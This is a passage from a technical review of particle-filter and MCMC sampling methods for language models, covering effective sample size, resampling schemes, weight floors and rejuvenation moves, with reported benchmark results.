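The ESS ratio is the ESS divided by the batch size. If it falls to a quarter of the value it has with fresh data, the learning rate halves. The method also caps weights at 8 for the update, but it calculates the ESS from the uncapped weights. Capping makes the weights more even, so an ESS calculated afterwards could be high even if the data were badly out of date.

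The method also subtracts from the rewards a baseline chosen to reduce noise, and the two changes worked best together. On MATH500, training with older data reached 71.6% accuracy in 93 GPU-hours, compared with 72.0% in 134 GPU-hours for training that waited for fresh data. On a longer task that used external tools, training with older data reached 27.8% on AIME 2025 in 169 GPU-hours, compared with 26.7% in 420. These experiments used models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and rewards that a program could check.

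A high ESS doesn't mean training is going well. In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to repair scientific software, rewarding it based on the results of running the repaired code. In one run, the average reward rose from 0.34 to 0.57 and then collapsed to 0.08, while the ESS stayed between 0.950 and 0.978 of its maximum throughout.

The fault was in the objective. Attempts that ran out of time or space usually scored zero, and the training rule lowered the probability of everything the model had written in them. Long attempts were often at the hardest repairs, so the model learned to write less per turn, going from 1,125 tokens to 327. It then needed more turns, reached the 50-turn limit more often, and received more penalties. The weights were nearly equal because the training data were at most one update old, so the updates accurately optimized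 a bad objective. When Geng and colleagues stopped training on the text of cut-off attempts, the reward rose from 0.49 to 0.91.

An estimate with a low ESS can still be accurate. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, used responses from an earlier version of a model to estimate how features of its internal activity had changed in a later one. After a single update, the ESS was between 369 and 485 out of 512. In a separate experiment that changed more of the model's layers, the ESS was 6 to 12 across the first three updates. They checked their estimates against fresh responses from both versions. For the feature they had chosen in advance, one estimate with an ESS of 6 was 0.0961, and the fresh samples gave 0.0964. For another feature in the same run, the estimate was +0.009 and the fresh samples gave −0.042, so the estimate had the wrong sign. The low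 ESS was a good reason to check the estimates, but finding out which ones were wrong required fresh samples.

### What a data pipeline could log

A pipeline that produces self-generated alignment data could record four measures for each prompt:

| Measure | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| ESS of the candidate weights, just before each resampling step | A few responses holding most of the weight | Copies, paraphrases and missing kinds of response |
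| Surviving lineages | Finished responses that all grew from one opening | Separate openings that lead to the same answer |
| Distinct meanings, with the weight of each | Many wordings of one answer | Kinds of response that no particle reached |
| Fresh samples from the base model | Kinds of response that the search keeps deleting | Kinds that the base model rarely or never writes |

The effective sample size is useful only if the program records it before resampling, since multinomial resampling always resets it. Lineages and distinct responses need separate counts because either can exceed the other. Ahmadi and colleagues used multinomial resampling with the model LLaDA-1.5 and counted an average of 2.7 surviving lineages and 6.9 distinct responses on MATH500. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the averages were 10.4 lineages and 5.9 distinct responses, so different lineages often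 produced identical text.

Fresh samples take the most compute, because the base model has to write complete responses that the pipeline may not use, but a developer could draw them for a random subset of prompts. A search is supposed to make low-reward responses rarer, so the comparison has to account for reward. Weighting each fresh response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ lets the developer estimate how common each kind of response should be under the reward-tilted target. If a kind should make up 10% of responses, 16 independent draws would still contain none of it 19% of the time, so its absence for one prompt is only weak evidence that the search pruned it. If such kinds are missing for most prompts, the search is probably pruning them.

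Fresh samples can also be used to estimate how much they have missed, with a rule that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. If 12 of 100 samples are each the only one of their kind, roughly 12% of the base model's probability lies in kinds that have not yet appeared. Xu uses a similar count as a warning sign, but also proves that no finite number of queries can rule out a missing region. A kind of response that the base model writes 1% of the time has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 fresh samples, and it takes about 300 samples to reduce that chance to 5%.

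## Which resampling scheme keeps the most alternatives?

If a pipeline is losing lineages, the resampling scheme is the easiest thing to change, because changing it takes no new model and almost no extra computation. Replacing multinomial resampling with another classical scheme saves some particles, but mostly those with middling weights. To keep low-weight particles, a program has to leave the weights unequal after resampling or distort the target a little. When programs have done both, the population has contained a correct answer more often, though the program doesn't always pick it.

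### Four classical schemes

Take four partial answers, A to D, with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and lay the weights end to end on a line from 0 to 1. A covers the first half of the line, B runs from 0.5 to 0.8, C from 0.8 to 0.95, and D covers the rest. Douc, Cappé and Moulines, in *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering*, describe four ways to draw a new population of four:

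- Multinomial resampling places four independent random points on the line and makes a copy of whichever answer each point lands on.
- Residual resampling multiplies each weight by four, which gives 2, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and hands out the whole numbers as guaranteed copies. A gets two and B gets one. The program draws the remaining place at random in proportion to the leftover fractions, 0.2 for B, 0.6 for C and 0.2 for D.
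- Stratified resampling cuts the line into four equal parts and places one random point in each.
- Systematic resampling places one random point in the first quarter of the line and puts the others exactly 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 further along.

With the answers in this order, the last three schemes behave identically. A always gets two copies, B always gets at least one, and only the last place is random.

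| Partial answer | Weight | Average copies | Chance of loss, multinomial | Chance of loss, other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 6% | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.2 | 24% | 0 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.6 | 52% | 40% |
| D | 0.05 | 0.2 | 81% | 80% |

Multinomial resampling keeps 2.4 of the four answers on average, and the other schemes keep 2.8. Nearly all of the improvement comes from keeping B and C more often, and D is almost as likely to disappear as under multinomial resampling.

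No unbiased scheme that returns equal weights, including these four, can keep D more than 20% of the time. In an unbiased scheme, an answer with weight $w$ receives $Nw$ copies on average, so the new population represents the same distribution as the old one over many draws. D must therefore average 0.2 copies. It has at least one copy whenever it survives, so it can't survive more than 20% of the time.

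Douc and colleagues prove that residual and stratified resampling never give noisier averages than multinomial resampling. Systematic resampling usually performs about as well as those two, but it has no such guarantee because one random number decides every copy. Suppose a program stores 16 partial answers that alternate between algebra and geometry, and each algebra answer should get 1.5 copies on average and each geometry answer 0.5. Systematic resampling keeps one copy of every answer half the time, and otherwise keeps two copies of every algebra answer and deletes all eight geometry answers. Multinomial resampling would delete all the geometry answers 1% of the time, and stratified or residual resampling 0.4% of the time.

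Douc and colleagues use a case like this as their counter-example and consider it rare, but it could still arise in a pipeline whose population alternates between responses to two different prompts. Shuffling the particles before resampling removes the problem.

Order matters for stratified resampling too. If the program lists the four answers as C, A, B, D, the stretch of line for B straddles two quarters, and B is lost when the points in both quarters miss it, which happens 12% of the time. Systematic resampling never loses B in any order, because its points are 0.25 apart and B covers 0.3.

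### Chopthin leaves the weights unequal

Equal weights are convenient, but the theory doesn't require them. *Resampling in conditional SMC algorithms* (Finke, Johansen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition, that the average total weight of a particle's copies must equal its original weight. A scheme can therefore keep D half the time instead of a fifth of the time if the surviving copy carries a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.25.

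Gandy and Lau (2015), in *The chopthin algorithm for resampling*, built a scheme on this freedom. The user chooses the largest ratio $\eta$ that the scheme may leave between any two weights. The program then computes a threshold $a$ and treats each particle according to its weight:

- Below $a$, it keeps the particle with probability $w/a$ and gives a survivor the weight $a$.
- From $a$ up to $\eta a/2$, it keeps the particle unchanged.
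- Above that, it splits the particle into copies that share the weight. The average number of copies is $2w/(\eta a)$.

It sets $a$ so that the expected number of particles is $N$. A small correction to the heavy particles makes the count exact and conserves the total weight.

For the four answers with $\eta = 5.83$, the threshold is 0.11. B and C are kept with their weights unchanged. D is kept 45% of the time, with its weight raised to 0.11, and A then stays as one copy with weight 0.44. The other 55% of the time, D is dropped and A is split into two copies of weight 0.275 each. The scheme keeps an average of 3.45 different answers, compared with 2.8 for systematic resampling. It is still unbiased, since D's average weight remains 0.45 × 0.11, or 0.05.

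The extra variety takes places from A, which gets 1.55 copies on average instead of 2, so the program explores fewer endings of its highest-weighted opening. This trade is worthwhile if the weights are mostly noise, but not if they are reliable.

In Gandy and Lau's particle filter simulations, Chopthin consistently beat the equal-weight schemes. Chopthin limits the ratio between the largest and smallest weights to at most $\eta$, which also puts a lower bound on the effective sample size (ESS). With $\eta = 3 + \sqrt{8} \approx 5.83$, the ESS after resampling is at least half the number of particles. Chopthin does not change a population whose heaviest particle has at most $\eta/2$ times the weight of its lightest.

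### A floor under the weights

Even chopthin rarely keeps a particle with a tiny weight. Suppose one of 16 partial answers has a million times the weight of each of the others, which can easily happen when a method multiplies the model's confidence over hundreds of tokens. Each of the other 15 then has almost no chance of surviving under any of the schemes above.

Ahmadi and colleagues therefore add a weight floor, the second part of the method in *Keep the Lineages Alive*. Before resampling, the program raises any weight below 1/N of the largest weight to that level. In the example, each of the 15 weak answers gets a sixteenth of the top answer's weight. Multinomial resampling then keeps about 7 different answers on average, systematic resampling about 9 and Chopthin about 13.

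The floor biases the result because resampling now preserves the altered weights instead of the original ones. The 15 weak answers went from almost none of the weight to 48% of it, the largest shift the floor can cause at one checkpoint with 16 particles. Typical shifts are much smaller. When Ahmadi and colleagues ran the method on GSM8K, the particles at the floor held 5.7% of the weight on average, some of which they held before the floor was applied.

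This bias favours responses that should be rare according to their weights. If a fragment has a low weight because the scorer misjudged it, the floor gives it time to recover. But the floor also protects fragments that have already turned abusive, so a pipeline with a floor needs a final check that can reject abusive responses.

The floor also can't be too high. If it is above about 17% of the largest weight, the ESS can never fall below half the population, so a program using that usual trigger would never resample.

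### Tests on diffusion language models

Ahmadi and colleagues tested the combination on LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B. Each model wrote 16 responses of up to 256 tokens in blocks of 32, and the program considered resampling after every block. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH-500 and two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. To separate the effects of the scheme and the floor, they ran all six combinations on the 1,319 GSM8K problems with LLaDA-1.5, using the model's own confidence for the weights:

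| Scheme | Surviving lineages of 16, no floor | Surviving lineages, with floor | Oracle coverage, no floor | Oracle coverage, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | 5.2 | 6.3 | 90.8% | 92.5% |
| Systematic | 6.2 | 7.6 | 90.8% | 93.6% |
| Chopthin | 7.5 | 10.0 | 92.9% | 94.2% |

Systematic resampling kept one more lineage than multinomial resampling but didn't raise coverage, as we would expect if the correct answers at risk were mostly weak ones like D. Chopthin with the floor nearly doubled the number of surviving lineages. It covered 60 problems that multinomial resampling missed and missed 15 that multinomial resampling covered, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to luck. It was not measurably slower, averaging 120 seconds per problem compared with 121.

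The floor mattered much more for Dream-7B, because its weights were far more uneven. On GSM8K, Chopthin alone raised the number of surviving lineages only from 1.06 to 1.10, and coverage fell from 78.5% to 77.3%. Adding the floor raised the number of lineages to 4.4 and coverage to 89.9%. On HumanEval, coverage was 49.4% with multinomial resampling, 52.4% with Chopthin, and 75.0% with Chopthin plus the floor.

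They also checked the earlier weights of the lineages that produced correct answers. On 87% of the GSM8K problems that LLaDA-1.5 got right with the new method, the weight of at least one such lineage had at some point fallen so low that multinomial resampling would probably have deleted it. For Dream-7B the figure was 96%. Another correct lineage might have survived in its place, so these percentages overstate how many problems were solved only because of the new method. But they do show that a low weight partway through a response is weak evidence that the final answer will be wrong.

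Whether the extra coverage became accuracy depended on how the program picked its final answer. These are the results for Dream-7B on GSM8K, with the model's confidence again supplying the weights during generation:

| How the program picks the answer | Multinomial | Chopthin with floor |
|---|---|---|
| Highest model confidence | 77.6% | 70.6% |
| Majority vote of all 16 responses | 77.7% | 72.9% |
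| Majority vote, counting identical responses once | 78.1% | 81.3% |
| Reward model | 78.2% | 86.7% |
| Perfect choice (oracle coverage) | 78.5% | 89.9% |

With multinomial resampling, the 16 responses contain only 1.2 different texts on average, so the rule for choosing among them hardly matters. The new method leaves many more texts to choose from, and a poor rule does harm. Picking by confidence favours the responses that would have survived anyway, and its accuracy was seven points below the baseline.

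A reward model doesn't fully solve the problem. Accuracy fell under that rule in one of twelve settings, Dream-7B on MATH-500 with weights from a process reward model, though coverage still rose by three points. The new method solved 23 problems that the baseline missed and missed 28 that the baseline solved, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

All of these tests used 16 particles and responses of at most 256 tokens. The best value for the floor is also unknown. On MATH-500 with LLaDA-1.5, accuracy kept rising as Ahmadi and colleagues raised the floor from 1/32 to 1/16 and then 1/8 of the largest weight.

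### Tests on models that write from left to right

A month earlier, *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) had tested Chopthin without the floor on three ordinary language models from the Qwen family. It used no reward model, and the target was the base model's distribution with every probability squared and renormalised, which favours responses that are already likely under the model. Each run had 32 particles, and the baseline was systematic resampling, which is a stronger baseline than the multinomial scheme.

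Across five benchmarks and three models, coverage rose in 13 of 15 settings, tied in one and fell in one, with an average gain of about two points. In the headline comparison, final accuracy matched or beat the baseline in 14 of 15 settings, by up to 10.6 points, but the two methods also choose their final answers differently. The baseline draws its answer at random in proportion to the final weights, while the full method takes a majority vote among distinct responses.

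When both arms used the majority vote, Chopthin won nine settings, tied two and lost four, with an average advantage of just under one point. The largest gain was for Qwen3-4B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy there was 29.8% with neither Chopthin nor the majority vote, 34.3% with either one alone and 40.4% with both.

A single ordinary response from Qwen3-4B did about as well, though. It scored 39.9% on GPQA and 82.0% on MATH500, compared with 81.8% on MATH500 for the full method. Qwen3-4B was the only one of the three models with post-training, so sharpening its distribution further may have helped little.

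To test whether the unequal weights matter once Chopthin has decided which particles survive, Ahmadi and colleagues let Chopthin allocate the copies as usual and then reset all the weights to be equal, which breaks unbiasedness. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this version kept as many distinct responses as unmodified Chopthin, about 15 of 32 compared with 13 under systematic resampling. However, it achieved only half of the 2.4-point gain in coverage, and the other half came from carrying the unequal weights forward.

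Neither study compares its sampler with the same number of independent responses. A program that never resamples keeps every lineage, and a high enough floor has the same effect. Some of the gains may therefore only show that these samplers resampled too harshly to begin with. This possibility is serious because Yu and colleagues found that repeated sampling covered more problems than beam search once there were enough finished solutions.

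Wang, Yu and colleagues report in *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* that a very low ESS during a run strongly predicts failure, but that the choice of resampling scheme makes only a limited difference. The limited difference is consistent with the GSM8K results above if the schemes in their paper all return equal weights. A developer who has already moved from multinomial to systematic resampling would probably gain little from trying the other classical schemes.

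### Weights that anticipate the ending

Resampling deletes fewer candidates when their weights are more even. Zhao and colleagues' twisted sequential Monte Carlo can even out the weights by using its forecasts of the final reward to guide which tokens the model generates, as well as to weight the partial responses.

Suppose the next line in each of 16 partial answers is either a guess, which the base model writes 90% of the time, or a careful check, which it writes 10% of the time. The twist function, which predicts the final reward factor, is 0.1 after a guess and 0.9 after a check. Under the target distribution, half of the answers should contain the check.

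If the base model writes the next line, only 1.6 of the 16 answers contain the check on average, and in 19% of runs none do. When some do, resampling copies them until they fill about half the population, so eight answers may descend from one or two. The program could instead multiply each line's base probability by its forecast before choosing. The check then has a probability of one half, so about eight answers contain it independently, and all the weights stay equal, so resampling doesn't need to delete any answers.

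Zhao and colleagues tested this by trying to get a small story-writing model to produce stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding such rare outputs helps identify harmful behaviour before release. Random sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one. Sampling particles from the base model and resampling them using learned twists also reached the target, but required many particles. When the twists also guided the choice of each token, the method needed orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling made no visible difference.

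The forecasts have to be good, and underestimates are especially harmful. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues, 2025), which calls twists shaping functions, requires that a forecast never be zero for a fragment that could still end well. A zero always deletes the fragment, however many particles are used. In a population of 16, a forecast that is above zero but far too low does nearly as much damage. Zhao and colleagues train their twists with an objective that heavily penalises such underestimates, hoping to avoid aggressive early pruning.

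In 1999, the statisticians Michael Pitt and Neil Shephard introduced the auxiliary particle filter, an older tracking technique with a similar purpose. It first estimates where each particle will probably go next and how well that position would fit the newest reading. It then resamples using each particle's weight multiplied by this estimated fit, moves the particles, and divides the estimated fit back out of the weights.

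For text, the preview could be the score of a trial continuation, like the one in the optional trial step of Entropic Particle Filtering. If D's preview is eight times that of A, B or C, its share of the draw rises from 5% to 30%, and its chance of disappearing under multinomial resampling falls from 81% to 25%. The program then divides each copy's weight by its preview, so D's copies keep a substantial weight only if their real continuations score as well as the trial did.

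Both techniques move weight towards fragments with better forecasts, and neither specifically preserves variety. If the forecast for one opening is too high, the population will narrow to that opening sooner.

### Resampling less often

A program can also preserve lineages by resampling less often, but only up to a point. If chance alone changes the log-weights, with variance $s^2$ per step, and the program uses multinomial resampling every $k$ steps, the chance per step that two lineages merge (1/ESS, spread over $k$ steps) is about

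$$\frac{e^{ks^2}}{kN}$$

This is smallest when $k = 1/s^2$, at which point the ESS has fallen to about 37% of the population. With $s = 0.5$, the best interval is four steps, and lineages last almost twice as long as with resampling at every step. Waiting 12 steps is worse than resampling at every step, because the weights become so uneven that each resampling deletes almost the whole population.

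By this measure, the usual rule of resampling when the effective sample size falls to half the population is close to optimal, with lineages merging only 6% faster than at the best threshold. The formula assumes a large population and weights that differ only by chance. If the weights contain real information, waiting to resample also wastes computation on fragments that should have been dropped.

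Resampling only when the effective sample size (ESS) is low need not make the sampling less accurate. In the toxic-story experiment, Zhao and colleagues got similar results with this approach and with resampling at every token.

### Copying the model's memory

Resampling text takes more work than copying the words. A language model caches intermediate results for every token it has processed so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole response to generate the next token. When a program replaces one particle with a copy of another, the copy needs the matching cache, and recomputing it would mean processing the entire shared opening again. Wang and colleagues avoid this by reordering the existing caches to match the new population.

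Memory is the tighter limit. A simple implementation builds N new caches while the N old ones still exist, so it briefly needs memory for 2N. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the peak to N + U, where U is the number of distinct particles that survive. In its runs with 64 particles, about 14 distinct ancestors remained after resampling, so the peak fell from 128 caches to 78. A scheme that kept 40 ancestors would need 104, so keeping more variety takes more memory, which matters on a graphics processor with little to spare.

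Azizi and colleagues report that their whole procedure took only 1.6 times as long as writing a single response with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, because the processor extends all the particles in parallel. Chopthin adds almost no time, since each call takes about a quarter of a millisecond, compared with 10 to 15 milliseconds to extend every response by one token.

A program with enough memory can also store the fragments that resampling drops. The method in *Beyond the Frontier* (2026) keeps earlier fragments eligible in later rounds, so a dropped fragment can return if its replacements turn out badly.

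## Can rejuvenation moves restore lost variety?

A better resampling scheme slows the loss of variety, but the copies it makes are still identical. A rejuvenation move changes the copies after resampling, using a random step that leaves the target distribution unchanged. For text, the usual step is to cut a response at a random point and rewrite the rest. This takes fairly little computation and varies the endings, but it seldom replaces an opening that all the copies share.

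### A step that leaves the target unchanged

Gilks and Berzuini (2001), in *Following a moving target*, combined particle filters with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that explore a distribution by changing a sample one random step at a time. Their method, resample-move, resamples as usual and then applies one or more of these random steps to the particles.

The most common kind of step follows the Metropolis–Hastings rule. The program proposes changing a particle from $x$ to $x'$ and accepts the change with probability

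$$a = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(x')\,q(x \mid x')}{\pi(x)\,q(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the target distribution and $q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$. If the program rejects the change, the particle stays as it is. The rule uses the target probabilities only as a ratio, so the unknown constant $Z$ cancels.

Suppose the target puts two thirds of its probability on plan A and one third on plan B, and the program always proposes switching to the other plan. It accepts every switch from B to A and half the switches from A to B. In a population of 300 with the right proportions, about 100 particles move each way. The step adds no bias because these moves balance, which keeps the proportions the same even though about 200 particles have changed.

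Now suppose resampling has left 16 copies that all follow plan A. About eight switch plans in the first step, and after a few more steps the average split settles near 11 to 5, which matches the target. Each copy takes its own random steps, so identical copies become almost independent after enough steps, as *Sequential Monte Carlo on large binary sampling spaces* (2011) points out. The paper recommends repeating the steps until the population's diversity stops rising.

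### Rewriting the rest of a response

To apply the rule to text, let $y$ be the current response and $|y|$ its length in tokens. The program picks one of the $|y|$ positions at random, keeps everything before it, and has the base model write a new ending. This gives a proposed response $y'$.

The probability of this proposal is $1/|y|$ times the base model's probability of the new ending. To go back, the program would have to pick the same position in $y'$, which has probability $1/|y'|$, and write the old ending again. The two responses share their opening, so under the reward-tilted target

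$$\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi(y)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y') - r(y)}{\beta}\right) \frac{p(\text{new ending})}{p(\text{old ending})}$$

and the ratio of the two proposal probabilities is

$$\frac{q(y \mid y')}{q(y' \mid y)} = \frac{|y|}{|y'|} \cdot \frac{p(\text{old ending})}{p(\text{new ending})}$$

Multiplying them cancels the base model's probabilities and leaves

$$a = \min\left(1,\ \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y') - r(y)}{\beta}\right) \frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right)$$

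The program needs only the two rewards and the two lengths. Faria and Smith (2025) point out in *Sample, Don't Search* that a developer could therefore use this move even with a closed model whose probabilities are hidden.

Suppose a 200-token response has a reward of 1, and $\beta = 0.5$. The program keeps the first 80 tokens and the model writes 170 new ones, which makes a 250-token response with a reward of 0.5. The reward factor is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and the length factor is 200/250, or 0.8, so the program accepts the new version 29% of the time. It would always accept the reverse change.

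The length factor is necessary because the program is less likely to pick any particular cut in a longer response. Without it, the chain would spend too much time on long responses, and a response twice as long as another would appear twice as often as it should relative to the shorter one. The reward model may already favour longer responses, and this error would add to that bias.

In a particle filter, the move usually has to work on partial responses. If they all have the same number of tokens, the length factor disappears, and the acceptance probability is the new partial response's score $V_t$ divided by the old one's, capped at 1.

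### Long chains against best-of-N

Faria and Smith built a method called QAlign from this move. It runs one chain of complete responses for each prompt, without a population or resampling, and takes a majority vote over the responses in the chain. For open-ended instructions, it chooses the response whose wording overlaps most with the others. Faria and Smith set $\beta$ so that the chain accepted about half its proposals.

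QAlign was tested on GSM8K with a reward model trained for mathematics and up to 4,096 responses per problem. Its error rate kept falling as computation grew. Best-of-N was ahead for a while before its error rate began to rise. With a general-purpose reward model, best-of-N started to get worse at a smaller budget.

Faria and Smith attribute the difference to the methods' target distributions. Under strong assumptions, drawing more responses for best-of-N has about the same effect as lowering $\beta$, so the reward model's mistakes have more influence. QAlign keeps $\beta$ fixed no matter how long the chain runs.

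They also compared methods using 1,024 responses per prompt from Tülu 3 8B, an open model, before its preference training. The benchmarks covered mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and, in IFEval, following detailed instructions:

| Method | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.5% | 52.1% |
| Weighted majority vote | 59.2% | 61.6% |
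| Majority vote | 62.3% | 59.7% |
| QAlign | 67.1% | 65.0% |

QAlign and best-of-N also differ in how they choose the final answer, so the gap between them doesn't show the effect of the moves alone. The weighted vote is a better comparison because it has the same target as QAlign but applies importance weights to independent responses. QAlign's lead over it was 7.9 points, but about two thirds of that came from IFEval, where the weighted vote did unusually badly. On the other four benchmarks the lead was about three points.

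These scores measure accuracy and don't show how many different approaches each chain included. Every chain also began with a single response, so any variety had to come from rewriting it.

### Choosing among independent drafts

The acceptance rule also works when every proposal is a completely new response. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) studied this version in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* as a way to combine models trained for different goals, such as accuracy and brevity. Given M independent drafts, resampling returns one with probability proportional to its weight. Metropolis–Hastings starts with the first draft and considers the rest in order, switching to each new draft with probability equal to the new draft's weight divided by the current draft's, capped at 1. It returns the draft it ends on.

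They prove that, for every M, the output of Metropolis–Hastings is at least as close to the target by many measures, including KL divergence. The proof also covers reward-tilted targets.

In the earlier example, blunt answers make up half the target but only 20% of the proposal's drafts. With two drafts, resampling returns a blunt answer 30% of the time and Metropolis–Hastings 32%. With eight drafts, the figures are 44% and 49%.

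The theorem covers returning one response. A developer who wants 16 varied responses would have to run the procedure 16 times with fresh drafts, since runs that shared the same few drafts would often return the same response. Kurennoy and colleagues also show that for responses built from many independent parts, the number of drafts either method needs can grow exponentially with length.

### Revising whole runs

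Particle Gibbs applies a Markov chain step to the whole run of a particle filter. Dang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement*, use it as follows:

1. Write one complete response and store every intermediate stage as the reference.
2. Run a particle filter from the start with the reference as one of its k particles. Resampling may copy the reference but may not delete it.
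3. Draw one of the finished responses in proportion to the final weights. It becomes the new reference.
4. Repeat from the second step.

Two passes of eight particles solved 93.3% of GSM8K problems with the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, compared with 92.3% for one ordinary pass of 16. A second version stops as soon as a response's reward passes a threshold. It solved 90.1% with an average of 2.9 particles, while the ordinary filter solved 88.6% with four. The early-stopping version no longer samples exactly from the target, because its stopping rule favours high rewards.

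Reserving a place for the reference makes results worse when the population is small. In a test with another diffusion model, using four particles and a single pass, particle Gibbs produced grammatically acceptable sentences 30% of the time, compared with 48% for the ordinary filter. With 64 particles, particle Gibbs did better, at 89% compared with 83%.

Dang and colleagues also report that the ESS of eight particles rose from 5.6 after the first pass to 7.8 after the eighth. That rise doesn't show whether the eight responses differed from one another.

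Repeated passes may not produce new openings. The reference always survives resampling, so if only one lineage lasts to the end of a pass, it must be the reference's. Every finished response then has the reference's opening, and so does the next reference. A developer who wants new openings still needs enough particles, or gentle enough resampling, for another lineage to last to the end.

### Deleting the last token

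VGB, the backtracking algorithm of Rohatgi and colleagues, revises a response while writing it. At each step, it makes no change with probability one half, which the proof needs for technical reasons. Otherwise it either adds a token or deletes the last one. The weight for adding a token is the base model's probability for that token times the score of the resulting fragment. The weight for deleting the last token is the current fragment's score.

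Suppose the current fragment has a score of 0.8, but the fragments that could come next have an average score of 0.2. When the program moves, it deletes the last token 80% of the time, because the high score now looks like a mistake. A sampler that only moves forward could not act on this information.

The algorithm balances every addition against the matching deletion, so if the final reward is exact, the complete responses it returns approach the reward-tilted target. This holds even if the scores of fragments are wrong by a bounded factor, though the errors make the process take longer.

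The process is slow even with perfect scores. A fragment's score then equals the average score of its continuations, so the program deletes as often as it adds, and the number of steps grows with at least the square of the length. A 40-line solution built line by line takes on the order of 1,600 steps, compared with 40 for a forward sampler.

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB with a small Qwen model that wrote test cases for a Python function. The lengths of the test cases matched the target better than those from a forward sampler. The shares of distinct test cases were 37.4% and 37.0%, a difference within the margin of error. To save time, the program stopped at the first complete response, which can bias the results.

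Like a rejuvenation move, VGB changes existing text by random steps that preserve a target distribution. But a rejuvenation move is meant to separate the copies that resampling creates in a population, whereas VGB works on a single response. VGB also changes one token or block at a time, so it can replace an opening only after deleting everything that follows.

### Why openings rarely change

A move that cuts a response at some token and regenerates the rest can change the opening only if the cut comes early enough. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) describes a proof that commits early to one of two kinds of argument. If that choice is made at token 20 of 1,000, a uniformly random cut comes early enough to change it only 2% of the time. The other 98% of moves rewrite later parts of the proof but keep the same kind of argument.

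The program also rejects most early cuts, because the copies it tries to change have already survived selection. Suppose the base model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and $\beta = 0.5$. The average reward under the target is then 2 standard deviations above the base model's average. For a response with that reward, the program accepts a complete rewrite of the same length only about 9% of the time. For a response 3 standard deviations above the base model's average, it accepts one less than 2% of the time.

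A move has a 2% chance of cutting early, and an early cut has a 9% chance of being accepted, so about one move in 550 produces a new opening. A late cut keeps most of the text that earned the reward, so the program accepts it more often, but all the copies still share their opening.

*Reasoning with Sampling* therefore cuts more often where the model's next-token prediction was uncertain. The acceptance rule then has to replace the length factor with the ratio of the probabilities of choosing that cut in the two responses.

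In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) tried both uniform and uncertainty-based cuts. Their proof requires the program to have some chance of starting again from nothing, since otherwise part of the opening could never change. They used the chains to write varied inputs for finding bugs in software. Bug-finding programs exercised more of the tested code when they started from these inputs than when they started from inputs written by ordinary constrained decoding.

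### Cost and slow mixing

Rewriting from a uniformly random cut point regenerates half the response on average. If a filter rewrites every particle once after each of ten resampling steps, it generates about 3.75 times as many tokens as it would without the moves. Different particles can move in parallel, but the steps of one chain must run one after another. Azizi and colleagues found that a Metropolis–Hastings sampler took 16 to 28 times as long as ordinary generation, depending on the model, and was far slower than their own particle method.

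A short chain may also end far from its target. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) examines chains and particle methods meant to sample from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution. It concludes that they behaved like a search for likely text and that changing how sharp the target was made little difference. A chain that mostly moves towards high-scoring text could reduce a population's variety.

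Parallel tempering tries to make large changes easier by running several chains with different values of $\beta$. A chain with a large $\beta$ accepts most rewrites, so it changes openings freely, and a chain with a small $\beta$ holds on to high rewards. From time to time, the program proposes that two chains swap responses. It accepts with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \exp\!\left[\left(\frac{1}{\beta_1} - \frac{1}{\beta_2}\right)(r_2 - r_1)\right]\right)$$

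where $\beta_1$ is the smaller value. With $\beta_1 = 0.5$ and $\beta_2 = 2$, the strict chain takes over a response that scores 1 lower than its own 22% of the time, and it always takes over one that scores higher. Each chain keeps its own target.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests parallel tempering after finding that chains strongly biased by a readability score often got stuck in highly repetitive text. Oh, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment*, used it to choose starting points for image generation. With the same number of reward evaluations, the resulting images matched complex prompts better than those from methods that used separate chains or no chains. The extra chains still take computation that a developer could use to generate new independent responses, each of which would have a new opening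 without having to pass an acceptance test.

### Variety within a flawed target

A valid move can only restore variety that the target contains. Suppose the base model writes flattering and frank answers equally often, and the reward model scores the flattering ones 1 point higher. With $\beta = 0.25$, flattering answers make up 98% of the target. After enough moves, 16 copies of one flattering answer become 16 different answers, but on average only 0.3 of them are frank. If chance had left five frank answers in the population, the moves would remove most of them. To keep more frank answers, the developer has to change the reward model or raise $\beta$.

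Paraphrasing the copies is an easier way to make them look different. But a paraphrase usually keeps the argument, including any mistakes, and takes on the style of the paraphrasing model. A developer could use paraphrases as proposals in a Metropolis–Hastings step, but would then have to compute how likely the paraphraser is to turn each version into the other.

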